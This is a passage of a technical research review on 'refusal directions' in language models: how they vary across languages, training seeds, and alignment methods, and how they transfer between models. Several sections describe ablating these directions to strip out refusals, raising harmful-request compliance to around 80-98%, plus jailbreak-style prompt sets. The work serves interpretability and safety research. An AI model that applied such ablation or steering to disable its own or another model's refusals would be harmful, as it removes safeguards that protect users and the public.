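Translating a prompt changes almost every token but keeps the meaning, so it is a good test of whether a refusal direction depends on wording. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. Ablating the English direction made models answer far more harmful requests in all 13. Ablating directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked nearly as well, with models answering near or above 90% of harmful requests across languages. Adding any of the directions they tried made models refuse more often in most languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions from different languages were close to parallel around the layer that gave the most effective vector.

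Harmful and harmless prompts lay further apart in some languages than in others. On a clustering score that reaches 1 for perfectly separated groups, English scored 0.50 in Llama 3.1 8B, and the four other languages measured scored 0.22 to 0.32. In Gemma 2 9B, the gap between English and the other languages was small. A model can therefore have the same refusal direction in two languages and still refuse much less reliably in one of them. Without any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B answered 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 2% in English.

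*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that directions from Bashkir and Tajik prompts had no measurable effect on refusal in any language, including their own. Directions from Belarusian prompts behaved like those from other languages in which models refuse reliably. The English direction still worked in every language tested.

Sampling error may explain why the estimate from Bashkir prompts fails. In the formula for sampling error, ρ grows a hundredfold if the gap Δ between the two means shrinks to a tenth of its size and the spread within each class stays the same. With 32 prompts per class, the expected cosine with the true direction then falls from 0.96 to 0.32. The failed estimate is therefore no evidence that the model uses a different refusal direction in Bashkir, and the success of the English direction suggests that it does not.

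### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The usual contrast compares harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. These sets differ in both harmfulness and whether the model refuses, so the difference between their means mixes the two properties. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by adding harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. The added requests clustered with requests of the same harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction, but with requests that got the same response at the last token of the template, just before the reply. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the mean difference at the first position and a refusal direction from the mean difference at the second.

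Steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so they needed another test to distinguish the two. After each instruction, they added a question about whether the instruction could cause harm, and prompted the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless instruction along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

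A reader of the authors' summary post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, argued that the second result may undermine the claim that this direction controls refusal, since a true refusal would decline to answer rather than say "No". The authors replied that the direction may work in a shallower way, by promoting words that express refusal in context. If so, the unchanged "No" is weak evidence that the model's judgement of harm stayed the same, because a push toward such words would produce "No" regardless of that judgement. The result for the harmfulness direction does not have this weakness, because the same push could not produce "Certainly".

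Llorente-Saguer provides independent evidence that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. In models whose weights had been edited to remove the refusal direction, a harmfulness direction still separated harmful from benign prompts about as well as before, with scores within 0.003 of the originals on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1. *HARC* (2026), a later fine-tuning method, builds on this finding by training models to couple the two directions.

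The harmfulness direction has its own measurement problem because it comes from the last token of the instruction, where punctuation differences have the most direct effect. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, the identity of that token explained the prompts' projections on this direction in 71 of 75 runs.

One of Joad and colleagues' results also fits badly with this picture. If activations after the instruction cluster by the coming response, the step from answered to refused should be similar for benign and harmful requests. Joad and colleagues read a token in that region and found a cosine of 0.10 between the two directions. They did not read the final token of the template, which could matter, but the more likely explanation is that the benign-refusal direction is poorly defined. When they computed it again from XSTest, the new version had a cosine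 of 0.15 with the old one and 0.53 with the ordinary harmful-refusal direction. The cosine of 0.10 is therefore weak evidence against clustering by response.

### The model's share and the estimator's share

In 12 models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, Llorente-Saguer found that a plain mean difference and a direction optimised to separate the same activations were on average 9 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.99. Changing how the activations were collected had a much larger effect. In the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer compared a direction from the final template token with one from *max-pooling*, which takes the largest value of each coordinate over all the tokens of the prompt. At the same layer, these directions were 73 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.29. Both separated harmful from benign prompts well, even when applied to activations collected the other way.

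Some of those 73 degrees come from the estimator, because a max-pooled vector combines coordinates from different tokens and usually matches none of the model's actual hidden states. The rest probably arises because the model carries different information at the instruction's tokens than at the end of the template.

When the kind of prompt, token position and fitting method are fixed, the estimated refusal direction varies little. The remaining variation is sampling error, which comes from the estimator and nearly vanishes with a hundred or so prompts per class. The variation between probe seeds and the failed Bashkir and Tajik estimates are most likely estimator problems too. Estimates also differ because the model has more than one direction to find. Harmfulness is distinct from refusal, different grounds for refusing add components of their own, and several directions can control the same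 behaviour. Which of these an experiment recovers depends on the researchers' choice of contrast and token. The choice of benign prompts alone can therefore produce a cosine of 0.7 between two published refusal directions for the same model. If Joad and colleagues' figures are typical, directions estimated from two samples of 128 prompts per class from one source should have a cosine of about 0.98. A clearly lower cosine between two training runs, measured in the same way and in the same coordinates, would therefore point to the training.

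## New random seeds: refusal directions in repeated training runs

The random seed for pretraining fixes a model's initial weights and the order of the text, and the seed for post-training fixes the order of the examples. Measuring how much each seed affects a refusal direction requires several complete pretraining runs on the same data, all followed by the same safety training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, which Chi-Wei Chang and colleagues released in October 2026, appears to be the first study of refusal with this design.

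Its base models come from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of models pretrained on 25 *data recipes*, which are corpora that differ in their sources, filtering, deduplication and mixing. At the largest size, 1 billion parameters, the collection has three models per recipe, each trained on 100 billion tokens and differing only in the seed. Benchmark scores varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of at most about 2 percentage points on most tasks.

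Chang and colleagues post-trained each of these 75 base models with two different seeds, producing 150 models. Every run had the same two stages, supervised fine-tuning on 866,138 examples, of which 110,800 concern safety, and then preference optimisation on 378,301 pairs of answers.

### Which requests the models refuse

Every model answered each of 3,212 harmful prompts 20 times. The prompts come from public benchmarks and are worded to get past a model's refusals. A classifier labelled each response as a refusal or not, which gave every model a list of 3,212 non-refusal rates. Chang and colleagues then correlated the lists of every pair of models. Each rate is based on 20 responses and has some noise, so even two identical models would not correlate at 1. The researchers corrected for this by dividing each correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}$, where a model's ρ measures how well the rates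 from two halves of its own responses agree.

| What the two models share | All 25 recipes | Main recipe only |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| The recipe and the pretraining seed, but not the run | – | 0.844 |
| The recipe | 0.811 | 0.814 |
| Neither recipe nor run | 0.779 | – |

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and a new recipe lowers it by only another 0.032. In all 25 recipes, models with the same base had correlations of at least 0.966, while models from two runs of the same recipe had correlations of at most 0.857.

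Even the correlation of 0.811 overstates how similar separate runs are, because some prompts are hard for every model to refuse. Chang and colleagues corrected for this using 1,212 prompts that each combine one of 300 requests with one of 91 standard wordings. For each model, they estimated the average effect of each request and each wording and subtracted both. The remaining values had a correlation of 0.946 between models with the same base, 0.421 between runs of the same recipe, and 0.365 between different recipes.

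The pretraining data matter more for how often a model fails to refuse. The data recipe explains 49% of the variance in models' average non-refusal rates, the pretraining run 32% and the post-training seed 19%. These shares are uncertain, and with a second classifier the pretraining run explained more of the variance than the recipe did.

The main classifier also makes many mistakes. It counted 53% of responses as non-refusals, but the estimate from an audit against human labels is 28%. Models with the same base give very similar responses, so the classifier could repeat its errors across them and inflate their correlation. To check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, without seeing the classifier's labels. With the hand labels, the correlation was still higher between models with the same base, by 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294), compared with 0.203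 using the classifier's labels on the same responses.

Some behaviours can vary more across post-training seeds than a correlation of 0.984 would suggest. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases in models fine-tuned on the same instructions with three seeds. Some biases were consistent, but others were near zero with one seed and much larger with another. The typical pattern appeared only after averaging over seeds.

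### A repeated seed does not repeat the run

Reusing a seed does not guarantee the same model. Chang and colleagues tested this by pretraining one base model twice more from its own seed, with the original code and data. The starting weights were identical to the last bit, but parallel hardware does not always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. In short test runs, nearly all of the 99 weight tensors differed by a few parts per million after one step. After 100 steps the difference was 2%.

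By the end of pretraining, the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed. The rerun still resembled the original slightly, and more than the 94% figure suggests. The cosine similarity between their weights was 0.110, against 0.0004 for different seeds. This is consistent with the distance, since two unrelated weight vectors of equal length are $\sqrt 2$ times that length apart, and 94% of that distance corresponds to a cosine of about 0.11.

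Rerunning training with the same seed produced refusals only slightly more similar to the original's than a different seed did. The mean correlation was 0.844 across the three same-seed pairs (each rerun with the original, and the reruns with each other), compared with 0.814 for different seeds and 0.985 for a shared base model. Even this small difference may not come from the seed. The first rerun correlated at 0.839 with the original and at 0.828 with the two base models whose seeds it did not share. On harmless prompts, the same-seed pairs agreed less than pairs with different seeds (0.819 against 0.851).

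A pretraining seed controls both the initial weights and the data order. To separate their effects, two further runs each shared only one of them with the original run. The correlation was 0.822 in both cases, compared with 0.823 when neither was shared. The effect attributed to a pretraining seed therefore depends on the particular run, and reusing the seed does not reproduce that run.

Post-training is much more repeatable. When Chang and colleagues repeated post-training on the same base models with the same post-training seeds, the new models' refusals had a correlation of 0.9999 with the original models' refusals, even though the hardware divided the work differently. The weights of the repeats were about 9 units apart, compared with about 35 for models with different post-training seeds.

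### Nearly parallel within a run, orthogonal between runs

The mean cosines quoted earlier were 0.947 between post-training seeds and −0.021 between pretraining runs. They come from twelve models trained with the main recipe, four from each of its three pretraining runs. Chang and colleagues estimated every refusal direction from the same 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, at layer 11 and the second-to-last token of the chat template.

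A cosine of 0.947 is an angle of about 19 degrees. If the sampling error that Joad and colleagues found in larger models is typical, two independent samples of this size would give directions with a cosine of about 0.99. These models all saw the same instructions, so sampling error should separate their directions even less. Most of the 19 degrees therefore comes from the post-training seed. Anyone comparing two alignment methods on one base model can use 0.947 as a rough baseline, because reshuffling the training examples could produce a cosine near that value.

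If directions from different pretraining runs were unrelated, their cosines would have a standard deviation of 0.022 in a residual stream of 2048 numbers, the usual width for a 16-layer model of this size. None of the 48 cosines between runs exceeded 0.046 in absolute value, which is about two standard deviations. Because each run's four directions are nearly parallel, the 48 cosines amount to roughly three independent comparisons, one for each pair of runs. Their mean of −0.021 therefore has a standard error of about 0.013, which makes it indistinguishable from zero.

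Uneven activations would normally raise this baseline, but not here. For two independent vectors with covariances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_1)\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_2)}}.$$

Within one model, the two covariances are similar, so the same few axes have high variance in both and the expression is large. In separately pretrained models, those axes point in unrelated directions. If one covariance is randomly oriented relative to the other, the expression averages $1/\sqrt d$, no matter how uneven each covariance is.

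The layer and token position where a direction works best were less stable than the direction itself. Arditi and colleagues' selection procedure found no position that met its criteria in all twelve models. Layer 11 at the second-last token met them in five, more than any other position. The four models built on the second pretraining run had three different best positions, although their post-training differed only in the order of examples. Before ablation, the models answered between 22% and 30% of plainly worded harmful requests. Ablating the direction at each model's own best position raised this to between 80% and 98%. Ablating it at layer 11 and the second-last token raised it above 90% in the models from two of the pretraining runs, but only to between 43% and 51% in those from the other run.

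### Separate runs use rotated coordinates

A cosine near zero is what one would see if each pretraining run ended up with its own arbitrary set of coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this idea in nine base models from the Pythia family, which have 70 million parameters, a width of 512 and different pretraining seeds. McCann passed ordinary text through the models and fitted a Procrustes rotation *R* between pairs of them. The distance of a rotation from the identity satisfies

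$$\|R-I\|_F^2 = 2d - 2\operatorname{tr}(R),$$

and for a random rotation the trace is close to zero, so the distance should be about $\sqrt{2\cdot 512}$, or 32.00. The observed mean was 31.99. On average, then, coordinate 17 of one model was orthogonal to coordinate 17 of another.

The models mix their coordinates rather than just reordering them. The distance from the identity alone doesn't show this, because a random reordering lies almost exactly as far away. McCann therefore searched for the reordering closest to each fitted rotation and found it still 29.6 away, about the same distance as for a random rotation.

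The same measure shows that much of the coordinate system was in place after about 2% of a Pythia training run. The fitted rotation between step 3,000 and step 143,000 had a distance of 16.81 from the identity. By the formula above, the cosine between a coordinate's directions at the two steps averaged 0.72. This result comes from one layer of one run.

McCann concludes that the models compute the same function in rotated coordinates, but the evidence that they are related by a rotation is stronger than the evidence that the function is the same. After rotation, a sparse autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed 85% to 99% of the variance in another model's activations. Its individual features matched much less consistently. Their activations on the same text had average correlations of 0.25 to 0.44 between models, up from almost zero without the rotation. Good reconstruction depends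 mostly on the directions with the most variance, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular feature or direction carries over.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. The output directions of autoencoders trained separately on each model matched across seeds at a mean cosine above 0.9, with no rotation applied. The best match among 4,096 random directions at this width would have a cosine below 0.2. Perhaps all the autoencoders started from the same random values and kept much of them. The fitted rotations use only the models' activations, so the autoencoders' starting values do not affect them.

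McCann also took steering vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers from one Pythia model and added them to the others without rotating them. They changed the other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's, which McCann calls "inverted" transfer. The term is misleading because the measure, the KL divergence between outputs with and without steering, is never negative and doesn't show whether the text became more or less positive in sentiment. A vector that points in an arbitrary direction can change a model's outputs a lot without having the intended effect or its opposite.

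Chang and colleagues looked for the same inversion with refusal and did not find it. When they ablated another run's unrotated refusal direction, the share of harmful requests that the model answered changed by between −1.3 and +1.8 percentage points. The two results are compatible because ablating a direction that a model hardly uses removes almost nothing from its activations, while adding a large vector along that direction can push the activations far outside their usual range.

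### What a rotation recovers

If two runs differ only in their coordinates, rotating one run's refusal direction should make it work in the other. For each of the twelve models, Chang and colleagues took the refusal direction from another run with the same post-training seed, rotated it, and ablated it in the model. They fitted the rotations on 512 further instructions, half of them harmful, pairing the two models' activations at every token except the first. They measured the effect relative to that of ablating the model's own direction.

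The average effect was 0.90 and the median was 0.99. Before the experiment, Chang and colleagues had decided that a model would count as a success if its effect was at least 0.5 and at least 0.3 higher than that of a rotation fitted on mismatched prompts. Eleven of the twelve models met this criterion, and the other scored 0.43. When the researchers rescaled every coordinate to equal variance before fitting, that model's score rose to 1.05, but a different model missed the criterion. The failures therefore seem to come from the fitting procedure rather than from anything unusual in those two models.

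Directions from another post-training seed on the same base model needed no rotation. Their effect averaged 1.01 and ranged from 0.81 to 1.26.

Chang and colleagues conclude that a rotation can transfer the direction from one run to another, but they don't claim that the result is the target's own direction. One reason, described earlier, is that a closer geometric match was not associated with a larger effect.

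The other reason is that about half of the paired activations used to fit the rotation came from the chat template, whose tokens are the same in every prompt. When Chang and colleagues refitted the rotations without these tokens, the cosine between the rotated direction and the model's own fell from 0.92–0.96 to 0.12–0.30 in the four models from the first pretraining run. So, at least in these four models, a rotation that matches two models on the words of the instructions does not match their refusal directions.

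An innocent explanation is that the best refusal directions lie at template tokens, and a map fitted elsewhere may not cover the relevant part of the space. A less favourable explanation is that fitting the rotation aligns the refusal directions directly. Half of the fitting instructions are harmful and the template's words never change, so the difference between harmful and harmless requests may account for much of the variation at those tokens. A rotation would then match that difference in the two models whether or not it matched much else. The control with mismatched prompts cannot distinguish these explanations, because shuffling the prompts destroys both kinds of correspondence. A rotation fitted on harmless prompts alone, with the template tokens included, would be a better test.

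### One number per prompt

Another way to avoid the coordinate problem is to compare the projections of prompts onto each model's refusal direction. These are single numbers, comparable between models even if the vectors are not. As noted earlier, they contain almost no estimation noise. At layer 11, projections of the same prompts correlated at 0.93 to 0.98 between models with the same base, but only at 0.42 to 0.67 between models from different pretraining runs. Models from different runs therefore differ more in their projections than in their refusals, contrary to what Chang and colleagues predicted.

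To see whether the two disagreements are related, they took pairs of models from different runs and checked whether the model with the larger projection on a prompt also refused it more. The correlation was 0.31 at layer 11, and 0.58 at layer 13 on the last token of the template. They chose the layer 13 position after exploring the first twelve models, then confirmed it on 72 pairs from the other 24 recipes. To check whether the correlation was high there simply because the model's answer was already determined, they controlled for the refusal that could be read off at that layer by applying the model's final output step early. The correlation was still 0.53.

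They then changed the projections to see whether the refusals would follow. Let *M* be the model they edit and *O* a model from another pretraining run. For each prompt, let $z_M$ and $z_O$ be the two models' projections, each standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over all prompts. The edit adds

$$\sigma_M\,(z_O - z_M)\,\hat r_M$$

to *M*'s activations at layer 13, where $\hat r_M$ is *M*'s own refusal direction and $\sigma_M$ is the standard deviation of its projections. It starts at the last token of the prompt and continues through the response. Afterwards, *M* has the projection on each prompt that *O* would have had, in *M*'s own units. *O*'s direction never enters *M*, so no rotation is necessary.

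If *M′* is the edited model and $M_{\text{twin}}$ is a model with the same base as *M* and another post-training seed, the share of the difference that the edit removes is

$$\text{closure} = \frac{r(M', O) - r(M, O)}{r(M, M_{\text{twin}}) - r(M, O)},$$

where *r* is the corrected correlation between two models' non-refusal rates. A closure of 0 means that *M* is no more like *O* than before. A closure of 1 means that it is as much like *O* as it was like its twin.

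| Projections given to the edited model | Mean closure |
|---|---|
| The other run's, prompt by prompt | 0.483 |
| Those of the other run's twin | 0.498 |
| The other run's, assigned to the wrong prompts | −1.229 |
| The other run's, at layer 11 and the second-last token | 0.029 |
| No change | −0.020 |

In the first three pairs, the edit raised the correlation from 0.80–0.84 to 0.89–0.90, compared with about 0.98 for twins. It closed 48.3% of the gap (95% interval 45.1% to 51.4%), and in nine more pairs it closed 49.5%. When Chang and colleagues assigned the same projections to the wrong prompts, the correlation fell to roughly 0.62, so the effect depends on which prompt gets which value, not on the general size of the edits. Using the projections of *O*'s twin worked just as well, as one would expect of a property of the pretraining run.

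Changing one number per prompt can therefore move about half of the difference between two runs' refusals, with a range of 0.40 to 0.62 across individual pairs. This is better evidence than the rotation test that the refusal directions of separate runs play a similar role, because it doesn't rely on a fitted map between the models.

This result is weaker evidence that these projections cause the natural differences between runs. *O*'s projections predict which prompts *O* refuses, and pushing *M* along its direction makes *M* refuse more. Any signal that pushed *M* toward refusal on the prompts that *O* refuses would make the two models more alike. A control that set the size of each push from *O*'s refusal rates instead of its projections would show how much of the reduction in the gap between the models is specific to the projections.

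### A stable direction that mostly read the last token

Chang and colleagues also estimated a harm direction, following Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness is clearest at the last token of the instruction. At first, this direction looked like the most stable in the study. In 21 of the 25 recipes, its projections correlated at about 0.99 between pretraining runs.

The high figure comes from the prompts. In 71 of the 75 pretraining runs, the identity of the instruction's last token explained 97% to 99% of the variance in the projections. Of the harmful instructions used for the estimate, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The difference of means thus had an easy distinction to pick up besides harm, and separate runs agreed because they were all reading the same token. (Llorente-Saguer found the opposite pattern in AdvBench and Alpaca, where the harmful prompts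 ended in full stops. The endings apparently depend on which release of the data one uses.)

In the remaining four runs, the last token explained only 3% to 5% of the variance, and the projections correlated at 0.13 to 0.18 with those of other runs of the same recipe. One of the four belongs to the main recipe, so anyone who studied only that recipe would have concluded that the harm direction is unusually sensitive to the pretraining seed. In most of the other recipes, it would have looked almost perfectly stable. When Chang and colleagues compared only prompts with the same last token, the correlation in the 21 apparently stable recipes fell to 0.74, within the refusal direction's range of 0.73 to 0.80.

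The refusal direction has the same problem to a lesser degree. At layer 13, the last token of the instruction explained 19% to 57% of the variance in projections onto this direction. With that variance removed, differences in projection still correlated with differences in refusal at 0.58, so the token does not account for the correlation.

### Smaller models and other safety data

All of these models have at most 1 billion parameters, come from one family and were trained with supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation but no reinforcement learning. The comparison of directions and the transplants use only three pretraining runs, all with the same recipe, and most of the uncertainty intervals account for variation between prompts but not between runs. Sharing a base model raised the correlation between refusals by 0.20 at 150 million parameters, 0.21 at 300 million and 0.17 at 1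 billion. It is unknown whether this increase shrinks further in larger models. Repeating the study at 7 billion parameters would take a lot of compute, since each pretraining run at that size has taken about 15,000 GPU-hours.

The choice of safety data in post-training has a much larger effect than the post-training seed. Chang and colleagues replaced the 110,800 safety examples with the same number from other public sources and post-trained the main recipe's base models again. With the new data, sharing a base model still raised the correlation by 0.178. But two models with the same base and different safety data correlated at only 0.558, compared with 0.814 for models from separate pretraining runs with the same safety data. Chang and colleagues had predicted the reverse, and they now limit their claim about pretraining runs to models with identical post-training.

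Nearly all of the drop came from test prompts in WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial requests. The original safety data included training examples from WildJailbreak, but the replacement data did not. On the WildJailbreak test prompts, the correlation between models with the same base fell to 0.39. On the other prompts it was 0.82, slightly higher than the correlation between separate runs with the same safety data.

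## Different alignment methods on the same base model

The repeated training runs varied the seeds and the safety data but always used the same training method. Developers can teach refusal by training a model to imitate good answers, compare better answers with worse ones, or reason about a request before answering it. Each method might produce a different direction in the same base model. Comparing aligned models with their base model can also show whether the direction existed before alignment.

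### Three methods on three base models

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, with three methods each. Their supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used 16,000 everyday requests from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning (Ra-SFT) added a chain of reasoning, written by GPT-4o, about whether the request was safe. The third method was odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which learns from pairs of a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$ by minimising

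$$-\log P(y_w) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y)=\frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)},$$

where σ is the logistic function. The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the better answer, and the second raises the odds of that answer relative to the worse one.

For each model, Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction at every layer from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In all three families, each method's direction differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The SFT and ORPO directions were always closer to each other than to Ra-SFT's, as one might expect, since SFT and ORPO share a loss term.

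The cosines also varied by layer. In Gemma, all three directions partly converged in layers 13 to 21, after which the cosine between SFT and ORPO fell slowly from 0.8 (37 degrees) to 0.72 (44 degrees). In Qwen, only SFT and ORPO converged in the middle layers, and Llama showed the weakest convergence. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, directions from different post-training seeds were only about 19 degrees apart, so the seed alone probably doesn't explain the difference between SFT and ORPO. But the 19-degree figure comes from much smaller models, and Nguyen and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of method and base model.

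They did measure how much the choice of prompts matters. When they resampled the 256 pairs, the resulting directions had cosines above 0.9 with each other, except in the early and middle layers of the fine-tuned Qwen models, where the cosines were 0.7 to 0.8. A cosine of 0.75 between two methods in those layers would therefore be weak evidence that the methods produce different directions. By the earlier formula for sampling error, a cosine of 0.75 between resamples with 256 prompts per class implies a ρ of about 200, compared with about 2.7 in Joad and colleagues' experiment, so the harmful and harmless means in those layers are very close together relative to the scatter around them.

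### What else differed between the methods

Nguyen and colleagues matched the training data only loosely, though they describe it as matched. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so they built its training set from 11,179 BeaverTails prompts, apparently without the Alpaca requests. Some of the difference between SFT and ORPO may therefore come from the data. The comparison between SFT and Ra-SFT is better controlled, because the prompts are the same and only the text of the answers changes.

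The Qwen models may also have started from a model that already had some alignment. Nguyen and colleagues call Qwen3 8B a reasoning model and switch its thinking mode on or off, a feature that Qwen3 models gain in post-training. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3 8B gave harmful answers to 33% of the requests in one benchmark, compared with 66% for Llama and 72% for Gemma.

Ra-SFT's direction may differ partly because Ra-SFT models reason before they refuse or comply. After Ra-SFT, the Gemma and Qwen models opened their replies to both harmful and harmless requests with a marker that starts a block of reasoning. If Nguyen and colleagues read the activations at the end of the prompt, as Arditi and colleagues did, they measured SFT models when they were about to refuse or comply, but Ra-SFT models when they were about to reason. Consistent with this explanation, the length of the direction relative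 to the size of the activations peaked in layers 22 to 27 in Llama and 22 to 30 in Qwen under SFT and ORPO, but rose only gradually under Ra-SFT. The reasoning block is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because Llama's Ra-SFT model refused some direct requests without one, and its direction was still further from the SFT and ORPO directions than those were from each other.

The similarity of the directions did not predict how well the models resisted adversarial requests. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 such requests that received a harmful answer.

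| Base model | Before fine-tuning | SFT | Ra-SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5 | 47.8 | 45.3 | 21.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.1 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 18.8 |

SFT and Ra-SFT gave similar results, while ORPO was much more effective. But ORPO's refusal direction groups with SFT's by cosine similarity, so two methods can produce fairly similar refusal directions in models that refuse at very different rates. A refusal direction is an axis along which harmful and harmless prompts differ. It doesn't show how far along that axis a disguised request falls, or how far the request must fall to trigger a refusal.

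### Circuits and steering

The methods also changed which parts of the network produce refusals. To locate them, Nguyen and colleagues ran a model on a harmful prompt and replaced one of its internal activations with the corresponding one from a harmless prompt. They measured the effect as

$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}}-L_{\text{harmful}}},$$

where *L* is the difference in the model's scores between the likeliest refusal token and the likeliest compliance token. A value of 1 means that the replacement makes the model respond as it would to the harmless prompt. A negative value means that the component works against refusal.

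The most important components depended on the base model as well as the alignment method. In Llama, the most important component after SFT was an attention head in layer 30, with an effect of −0.33. After Ra-SFT it was the feed-forward block of layer 31, at +0.90, and after ORPO the effects were spread over several feed-forward blocks. In Gemma, the effects were spread almost evenly after both SFT and ORPO, from +0.24 to +0.47, while after Ra-SFT feed-forward blocks had opposite effects (−0.44 and +0.25). In Qwen, feed-forward blocks were the most important under every method.

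Some of these rankings are unreliable. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the new ranking of Gemma's components had a correlation with the original ranking of 0.93 after Ra-SFT, but only 0.45 after SFT and 0.39 after ORPO. Low correlations are expected when all the components have similar effects, but they mean that the exact order in the SFT and ORPO models carries little information.

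Steering toward refusal gave no consistent ranking of the methods either. Nguyen and colleagues steered each model along its own direction, in the layers where that direction was longest. In Gemma, steering reduced the rate of harmful answers more after Ra-SFT (from 36.0% to 17.2%) than after SFT (from 43.2% to 35.2%). In Qwen, the reduction was larger after SFT (from 32.8% to 5.6%) than after Ra-SFT (from 32.4% to 30.8%). After ORPO, Gemma gave so few harmful answers (3.2%) that steering had almost nothing to improve. These figures come from single runs on 250 prompts, so a rate near 40% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

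The effect of steering on general-knowledge scores depended more on the base model. Gemma's score hardly changed. Qwen's fell from 59% to 30% after SFT at the strongest setting. At half that strength, Llama's fell to 0% after SFT and after ORPO, and to 4% after Ra-SFT. Guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions, so a score of zero means the model had stopped giving usable answers. Any drop in harmful answers at that strength would be weak evidence about refusal.

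Nguyen and colleagues did not steer a model trained with one method along the direction from another method, so their results cannot show whether the directions have the same effect.

### Carrying directions between models with the same base

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the Llama 3.1 8B base model with two post-trained versions. One is Meta's Instruct model, and the other is Tulu 3 SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI made with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. The paper treats the SFT model as an intermediate stage, but the two versions come from separate organisations and training pipelines. It also moves directions between the two, which tests whether different post-training recipes make interchangeable directions.

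They first compared truthfulness directions, computed as the mean difference between activations on true and on false statements. The directions from all three models had high cosine similarity to one another. On the Instruct model, a classifier built from the base model's direction was about as accurate as one built from the Instruct model's own, with differences from −2.3 to +3.8 percentage points across six datasets. The base model's direction also steered the Instruct model about as well as its own did. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible shift toward the opposite answer, the Instruct model's own direction scored 0.62 to 0.88, and the base model's direction scored within 0.04 of it on every dataset.

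For refusal, by contrast, Du and colleagues found a very low cosine between the base model's direction and those of the two post-trained models. They estimated the directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They then ablated each direction on 100 harmful requests, added it on 100 harmless ones, and counted the replies that opened with a standard refusal phrase.

| Model tested | Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused, after ablation | Harmless requests refused, after addition |
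|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No intervention | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| Tulu 3 SFT | No intervention | 99% | 1% |
| Tulu 3 SFT | Tulu 3 SFT | 79% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 SFT | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | Tulu 3 SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

The two post-trained models' directions are largely interchangeable. When the SFT model's direction was used in the Instruct model, without a rotation or other map, it had 98% of the effect of the Instruct model's own direction when added and 64% when ablated. This is better evidence that different training recipes produce directions with the same function than any of the cosines in Nguyen and colleagues' study, but it covers only one pair of models and only transfer from SFT to Instruct.

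The base model's direction had little effect in the Instruct model, with 8% of the effect of that model's own direction when added and 3% when ablated. Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions have "limited forward transferability", and they report the same for Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. But adding the base direction to the SFT model made it refuse 85% of harmless requests. Transfer from the base model therefore depends on the post-trained model and on whether one adds or ablates the direction.

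In the table, ablating the SFT model's direction reduced refusals by 62 percentage points in the Instruct model but by only 20 in the SFT model itself. Models can thus rely on the same direction to different degrees. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found something similar in OLMo 2 1B, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. The refusal directions at every stage from SFT onward were highly aligned with the final one, but ablating the SFT checkpoint's own direction removed far fewer refusals than the same test did in later checkpoints. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning may have made the models more dependent on a direction that SFT had already put in place. However, both SFT models come from the same institute, so a peculiarity of its training data could also be responsible.

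### Did the direction exist before alignment?

In the OLMo checkpoints, SFT seems to create the refusal direction. The base model refused few of the 60 harmful prompts that Labunets used, and ablating its mean-difference direction changed almost nothing. All the post-trained checkpoints refused nearly every prompt.

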